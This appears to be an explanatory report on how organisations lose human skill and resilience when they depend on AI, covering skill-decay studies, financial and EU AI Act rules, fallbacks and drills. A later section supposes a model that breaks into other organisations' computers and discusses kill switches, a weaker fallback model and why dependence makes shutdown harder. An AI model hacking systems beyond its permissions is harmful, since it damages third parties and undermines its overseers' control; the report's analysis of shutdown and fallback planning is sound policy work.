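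This predicted collapse follows from the simulation's assumptions, several of which an employer could change. The simulated people delegate whenever the AI is better, with no manager to stop them, and the AI can do about 70% of their work. Recruits start only as skilled as the current average, although the researchers report similar results with a fixed starting level. The threshold of 0.85 comes from random variation among the simulated people. Without that variation, a fully skilled group that delegates nothing stays stable until the AI matches a human expert.

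The evidence for the model is limited. Park and colleagues turned the Polish result, a relative fall of 21% in 12 weeks, into a forgetting rate of 2% a week. Because they set the rate to match that one result, the match doesn't test the model. They also wrote that the AI had been removed in Poland, although it was still in use on some days. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of average skill, which is a very rough conversion. The model also fits school maths scores in 15 countries well when internet use is taken as a proxy for delegation, but many other things affect those scores.

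Park and colleagues accept that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The Norwegian trial also casts doubt on the forgetting rate for colonoscopy. By Park and colleagues' measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and later models scored higher. If the threshold is real, tests of professionals working without AI should eventually show a steep fall in performance. The model can't predict when, because its simulated steps don't correspond to months or years.

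### How quickly skill comes back

Recovery is slow in the model because people learn slowly when they have no skill to build on. Without AI, someone at half skill learns about 25 times as fast as someone at zero. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated to AI for a decade might need centuries to recover.

Their equation predicts a milder outcome for most workplaces, because learning speeds up as skill returns. If an accountant at half skill needs a year without AI to reach 80%, one who starts from zero needs a little over four years. Recovery would take centuries only if learning were very slow, as it is at the speed Park and colleagues estimated from national school scores. At that speed, even the half-skilled accountant would need about a hundred years, so the estimate can't describe one person's retraining.

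Real examples of recovery are hard to find. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, and notes how little anyone records about organisations afterwards. For example, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that was biased against women, but nobody outside the company knows whether the tool had changed its recruiters' judgement. AccComp's figure of two years is therefore one of the few available, and it comes from a single office.

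Two years is far too long to help in an outage of a few hours, when an operator has to rely on the skill its staff already have. In the earlier example of repair backlogs, staff working without AI could clear 40 faults an hour and reached the point of no return after about 2.9 hours. If lost practice cut their rate by a fifth, to 32 an hour, they would reach it after about 2.6 hours. In this example, losing the AI does much more damage than the lost practice. A severe loss of skill matters more, since staff who could repair nothing would have only 1.8 hours. Lost skill also matters more in a withdrawal, when staff may have to manage without the AI for months.

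### Staff who never learned

One of AccComp's accountants had never learned to handle fixed assets by hand, because she had started around the time the program arrived. People like her need full training rather than a refresher course, which is meant for people who once had the skill.

Each year, ordinary turnover increases the share of staff who have never done the job by hand. Suppose everyone at a company can do the job by hand when the AI is introduced, but 10% of staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the AI-assisted way. Even if nobody forgets anything, only 48% of staff will know how to do the job by hand after seven years, and 12% after 20 years. A company could pass a drill in its third year with the AI and fail the same drill in its fifteenth because the staff had changed.

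Rohde argues that employers make this worse when they let AI do beginners' work and hire fewer beginners, since people become experts by doing that work. Rohde presents no new data, but the programming experiment supports part of the argument, because the developers with AI learned less about finding errors. But the students whose chatbot gave only hints had no measurable loss. A company that wanted people to learn as well as finish quickly could use AI to train more of them.

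### How much practice is enough

No experiment has established how much practice without AI people need to maintain a skill. In Park and colleagues' simulation, with the AI's ability set at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but 0.31 is well below the 0.5 they treat as resilient. Reaching 0.5 required doing 40% of tasks without AI, or two days a week, which few employers would accept for every task.

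The Polish doctors worked without AI for nearly half their examinations and still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, that much practice without it was not enough by itself to prevent it, perhaps because nobody was checking how well the doctors did on those days. A clinic could compare each doctor's results with and without AI every few months and discuss any gap with the doctor.

For a utility or a software company, a few realistic exercises are probably more useful than a fixed quota of AI-free days. Staff should have to find a fault that nobody has described to them, using only the tools they would have in an outage, and someone should score the result. New staff should do the exercise without an experienced colleague beside them, because a team's average score may not show that only two people know what to do. AccComp would probably have discovered its problem years earlier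 if it had asked each accountant to complete one tax report by hand.

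## Rules and proposals for surviving the loss of AI

No rule required AccComp to test whether its accountants could work without their software. Banks in Britain and the European Union must check whether they could keep serving customers after losing a technology supplier. Hospitals, utilities and most other users of AI have less specific duties. The laws written for AI deal mainly with whether it works properly, and much less with what happens when it is gone.

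### Two questions about the same system

Regulators want to know whether an AI system is trustworthy, meaning accurate, fair, secure and under human supervision, and whether the service it supports would survive without it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford argues that being trustworthy does not make a system safe to depend on. A bank's lending model can be accurate, fair and well documented, and still be the bank's only way to decide who gets a loan.

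| | Rules on trustworthiness | Rules on resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | The AI system | The service that customers receive |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias or secrecy | The service stops or recovers too slowly |
| What they expect of suppliers | Documents about the model | A plan for managing without them |
| Main example | EU AI Act | EU and UK financial resilience rules |

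Inside a company, different people usually handle the two sets of rules. At a bank, for example, an AI committee approves the lending model while another team plans for emergencies, and Shelby says the two groups rarely share a list of systems. The emergency planners may therefore not know that the bank can no longer lend without the model.

Britain's financial regulators already require firms to identify their important services and set a limit on the disruption each could tolerate. Firms must show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. These rules apply to AI as to any other technology, so the main problem is that firms may not be applying the rules to their use of AI.

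### One bank's payments, step by step

Shelby proposes a method with five steps:

1. List the AI that each important service depends on, including AI inside products from other companies.
2. Rank each AI system by its importance and by how easily the firm could replace it.
3. Set a tolerable level of disruption that covers wrong answers as well as lost hours.
4. Prepare a fallback and test it.
5. Add up everything that depends on the same supplier.

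In the ranking, a system is "substitutable" if another model could replace it within a reasonable time. It is "degradable" if the service that relies on it could continue in a reduced form, by hand or with simpler software, and "irreducible" if the service would stop. Important services that rely on irreducible AI need the most attention.

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that has replaced its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model is irreducible if the bank deleted the old rules, and degradable if it kept them up to date. In the second case, the bank appears to have a fallback.

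An example with invented numbers shows why the bank should test its fallback, even if it looks adequate. The model stops 1,000 payments a day for staff to check, which takes all their time. The old rules are cruder and would stop 5,000. The bank has decided that no payment should wait more than four hours. When the model fails and the old rules take over, staff can check only a fifth of the stopped payments as they arrive, so a queue builds up. A payment stopped one hour into the failure would already face a four-hour wait, and any stopped later would wait longer than the bank allows.

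Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". This bank could limit the old rules to the riskiest payments, so they stop only 1,500 a day. The wait would then reach the limit after eight hours, though the bank would miss more fraud. The bank can find all this out without delaying any customers by running the old rules alongside the model for a day and counting the payments they would have stopped.

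The last step often uncovers a staffing conflict. If the same supplier also provides the bank's customer-service chatbot, both systems will disappear together, and the bank may have planned to cover both with the same 50 employees.

The method is sensible but untried, and its examples are hypothetical. Shelby accepts that the rankings depend on judgement. Another weakness is that the method puts important AI with a substitute model in the same tier as important AI with a manual or simpler alternative. The two are about equally safe in an outage, but a shutdown order could also cover the substitute model, while the bank's old rules would be unaffected.

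### Why downtime rules miss a declining model

A limit on downtime does not protect against a model that keeps running but becomes less accurate. In the same invented bank, criminals attempt 100 fraudulent payments a day. The model normally catches 90, and the old rules would catch 60. Losing the model for a full day lets through 30 extra frauds. If its catch rate instead falls by one percentage point a week for ten weeks, the model lets through 385 extra frauds, and the bank records no downtime.

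Shelby suggests testing the model regularly on cases with known answers. With 200 such cases a week, a fall from 90% to 88% would be hard to tell from chance, but a fall to 80% would be obvious. The bank also needs to decide in advance when to stop using the model, which depends on how well the fallback works. A model that catches 80 frauds is better than rules that catch 60, so the bank should keep it running while engineers look for the cause, and perhaps run the old rules beside it.

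Monitoring is harder when the bank rents the model, because the supplier can change it without notice and the bank cannot inspect its internals. The bank can still test the model on known cases, since this requires only the model's answers. But it has to keep replacing those cases as criminals change their methods, or the tests may not show that the model misses newer kinds of fraud.

### Financial rules in force and the companies they cover

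The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its *Chapter V*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and mark those that support critical functions. Firms also need a strategy for leaving the suppliers of those functions without interrupting their own service. The first annual report under DORA found that outside companies caused a third of IT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

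DORA also allows European supervisors to oversee the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors chose these suppliers. They collected the firms' registers, then judged each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

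| Regime | Designated suppliers on 3 December 2026 | Specialist AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under DORA | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | None |
| UK | 9: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 | None |

Britain's first four designations of companies as critical third parties, all of cloud companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added the other five on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

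Neither list includes Anthropic or OpenAI. UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so they don't necessarily supervise the AI models that Google and Microsoft supply alongside cloud computing. A bank that reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud could therefore be using a model that regulators don't supervise, even though they supervise the cloud service that hosts it.

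European officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but that there is no timetable. In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first designations but said that specific AI firms may have to follow.

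Designation would probably help most by giving supervisors information. After the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, customers could not find out whether Claude had failed because of the data centre in Memphis. A supervisor with the power to demand documents could find out, and could also check whether a bank's main and backup models shared a building. Supervisors have already asked banks directly about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

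Designation gives supervisors only limited control, however. Under DORA they can inspect a supplier and recommend changes, but they cannot simply order it to make them. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily turnover per day for up to six months, which adds up to about half a percent of a year's turnover. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some risk managers also doubt how far European supervisors can control American companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

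Supervision does not provide a backup either. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, British firms are still responsible for their own contingency plans. A bank that put less effort into those plans because a regulator was inspecting its supplier would be worse prepared than before.

### What the AI Act adds for utilities

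The EU AI Act covers many more industries than DORA, but it contains much less about losing AI. Under the Act, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage their risks, test their accuracy, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee and stop them.

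These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). They generally won't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. A utility could therefore use an older system for years without its supplier having to meet them.

The definition of a safety component also leaves a gap. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. An AI system that plans repairs or forecasts demand could fall outside this definition, even if the utility would struggle after a week without it.

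The Act requires a safe way to stop the AI systems it covers. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but a utility doesn't have to prove that water would keep flowing after someone stopped the AI. Utilities and hospitals have a broader duty to plan for continuity under another EU law, NIS2, but it has no equivalent of DORA's direct supervision of critical suppliers. New York's audit of its utilities covers the first of Shelby's steps, the list of AI systems, but not the tolerances or the tests.

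### Why authorities may hesitate to switch off a dangerous model

Few of these rules were written for an ordered shutdown, although that is when preparation matters most. For example, hundreds of hospitals and electricity companies might be using the same model when investigators find that it has begun breaking into other organisations' computers. Switching it off would stop the attacks, but all those hospitals and companies would lose patient alerts, fault diagnosis and repair plans at once.

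*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting with British officials, compares such a model to a bank that is "too big to fail". The damage from a shutdown makes that option less attractive to whoever has to decide, and gives everyone who would suffer a reason to oppose it. It may therefore be hard to agree on who has the right to decide. The essay predicts that some of the opposition will come from people emotionally attached to an AI system.

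A simple calculation shows how dependence affects the decision. An authority that counts only expected harm should switch the model off when

chance that it is dangerous × harm from leaving a dangerous model on > harm from switching it off

In an invented example, a dangerous model would do €100 billion of harm and switching it off would cost €2 billion, so the authority should act once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If dependence grows until a shutdown would cost €20 billion, the authority should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. If a good fallback cuts the cost to €200 million, it can act at 0.2%. Early evidence about a model is likely to be uncertain, so whether the threshold is 0.2% or 20% could determine whether anyone acts in time.

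Acting on weak evidence also means more false alarms. At a probability of 0.2%, only one alarm in 500 would be real, and hospitals would not put up with many false ones. A fallback therefore has to be easy to reverse as well as cheap.

No shutdown of this kind has happened to test the argument. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude gives it some support, but that dispute was about contract terms, and the department might have moved much faster if Claude had been doing damage.

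European law already gives authorities some power to order a shutdown. Under DORA, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks (Springlex, 2022). Authorities must also consider whether the suspension would endanger the firms' own services, and give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. These requirements are sensible for a badly managed cloud company, but much less so for a model that is doing harm now. The power doesn't yet extend to Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither is on the list of critical suppliers.

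The AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power, in force since 2 August 2026, to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Its reported actions so far are much milder. In August it used its new enforcement powers for the first time, to demand information on security and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission did restrict a model, European hospitals could lose it while American ones kept it, and the Act doesn't require the supplier to have a replacement ready.

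AI companies are also preparing to stop their own systems in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that large AI systems run on many computers, so no single switch can turn them off, and describes companies' efforts to detect suspicious behaviour and stop the agents responsible. Companies may have to do this within minutes. For a customer, the shutdown would be as sudden as an outage, but they might not be able to wait for the service to come back.

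### Temporary replacement by a weaker model

One proposal, known as *safe fallback*, is to prepare for a shutdown by keeping a weaker but more trusted model ready. Regulators would require this of AI suppliers, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. A shutdown would then go roughly as follows:

1. The supplier and its customers agree in advance on what would trigger the change and test the older model on each important task.
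2. When there is credible evidence of danger, the supplier notifies customers and sends their requests to the older model, with instructions already adapted to it.
3. Customers put extra staff on the most important tasks.
4. Engineers investigate the newer model and bring it back only after fixing the fault.

The proposal would make acting early less damaging, because a replacement can be very useful without matching the newer model. In the repair-backlog example, a weaker model that let staff clear 80 faults an hour instead of 40 would delay the point of no return from about three hours to almost seven. At 100 repairs an hour, the rate at which new faults arise, the backlog would not grow.

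Cost is one objection to keeping an older model as a backup, though probably not the most serious. The older model can run on many of the same computers once the newer one is off. Testing is the larger expense, because every customer has to adapt its tasks to a model it hopes never to use and check that they work. Suppliers would also have to maintain old models they would prefer to retire.

The gap in ability is harder to overcome. A company may have adopted AI for a task only because the newest model could do it, so an older model can't take over. For example, an older model might be unable to maintain software that a stronger model has written and maintained. This problem will become more common as companies give AI harder tasks. A regulator could ask firms to keep another fallback for any essential task that the approved older model can't do.

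The replacement could also have the same flaw. Two models from one supplier may share training data, methods and the software that runs them, so a fault in any of these could affect both. Even a model from another company may make similar errors. Before relying on the older model, the supplier would have to find out whether it shares the cause of the danger, and might have very little time. The older model is weaker, which would at least limit the harm it could do.

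If a model has rewritten software or changed a network's settings, those changes remain after the model is off, and its replacement inherits them. Engineers would need a record of what the model did and a copy of the system from before the changes. Otherwise, they might spend the emergency working out which changes to trust.

Regulators could set a target for essential services, such as requiring a hospital or chemical plant to show that it can operate safely for 72 hours without AI from any supplier. That would cover most outages, but not a long shutdown while a dangerous model is investigated. Each operator's plan should specify who can switch the AI off without waiting for permission. When the AI returns, it should only give advice at first, while staff stay in control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

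### What each remedy covers and costs

Organisations can prepare in several ways, and the cheapest one for an outage may be useless in an ordered shutdown.

| Remedy | Outage | Withdrawal | Shutdown of all similar models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Helps unless both fail together | Helps | No help | Testing tasks on two models |
| Model on the customer's own computers | Helps, even without the internet | Helps while the licence lasts | No help if the order covers it | Equipment, specialists and often a weaker model |
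| Simpler automatic control | Helps | Helps | Helps | Upkeep and lower efficiency |
| Trained staff | Helps if the task can wait for them | Helps | Helps | Wages and practice time |
| Drills without AI | Show whether the fallback works | Same | Same | Slower work during the drill |

The most common advice is to keep a second supplier, which suits most office work. The extra testing continues after setup because models change so often. If a company has 100 tasks, each needs a day of testing for every new model, and each supplier releases four models a year, a second supplier adds 400 days of work a year, or nearly two full-time jobs. Even while both suppliers are working, the company can give both models a sample of the same work and investigate their disagreements, which can reveal an unnoticed decline in one of them.

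A locally held model is more valuable to a control room or hospital that could lose its internet connection. It works best if staff use it every day for routine tasks and keep the rented model for difficult ones, because then they know the fallback works. But local copies make it harder for an authority to shut a model down. It can fairly easily tell one supplier to stop a model in its data centres, but thousands of copies in hospitals and substations would need thousands of people to switch them off. A register of who holds the copies would help.

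Simpler automatic control is the only realistic fallback for tasks that can't wait for a person. Home batteries, for example, can follow fixed rules. The service will be less efficient, but the fallback doesn't depend on any AI company and isn't affected by an order that covers AI models. Someone has to keep the rules up to date, which is easy to neglect when the AI is working well. For a critical and fast process, this fallback is probably the first remedy to pay for.

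Trained staff can handle problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but keeping many of them is expensive. In the repair example, a company would need two and a half times as many staff to clear 100 faults an hour by hand, which would probably cancel most of the savings from AI. A more realistic aim, as for the telephone carriers, is to keep enough people for the most dangerous faults and give them regular practice in diagnosis.

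Drills make the other remedies much more reliable, though they protect nothing by themselves. Suppose an outage costs a company €1 million if its fallback works and €10 million if it doesn't, and an untested fallback has a 30% chance of failing. The expected cost is €3.7 million. If regular drills cut that chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to €1.45 million. With one such outage every five years, the drills are worth up to €450,000 a year. Most organisations don't know how likely their fallback is to fail, and the first drill is the cheapest way to find out.

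A company that prepares for losing its AI receives only part of the benefit. When a utility can't repair its network, the largest losses usually fall on its customers, and a bank that fails to process payments can hold up other banks. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore hold too few drills and keep too little spare capacity. Regulators have good reason to require essential services to hold realistic drills without AI, and to see the results, including the failures.
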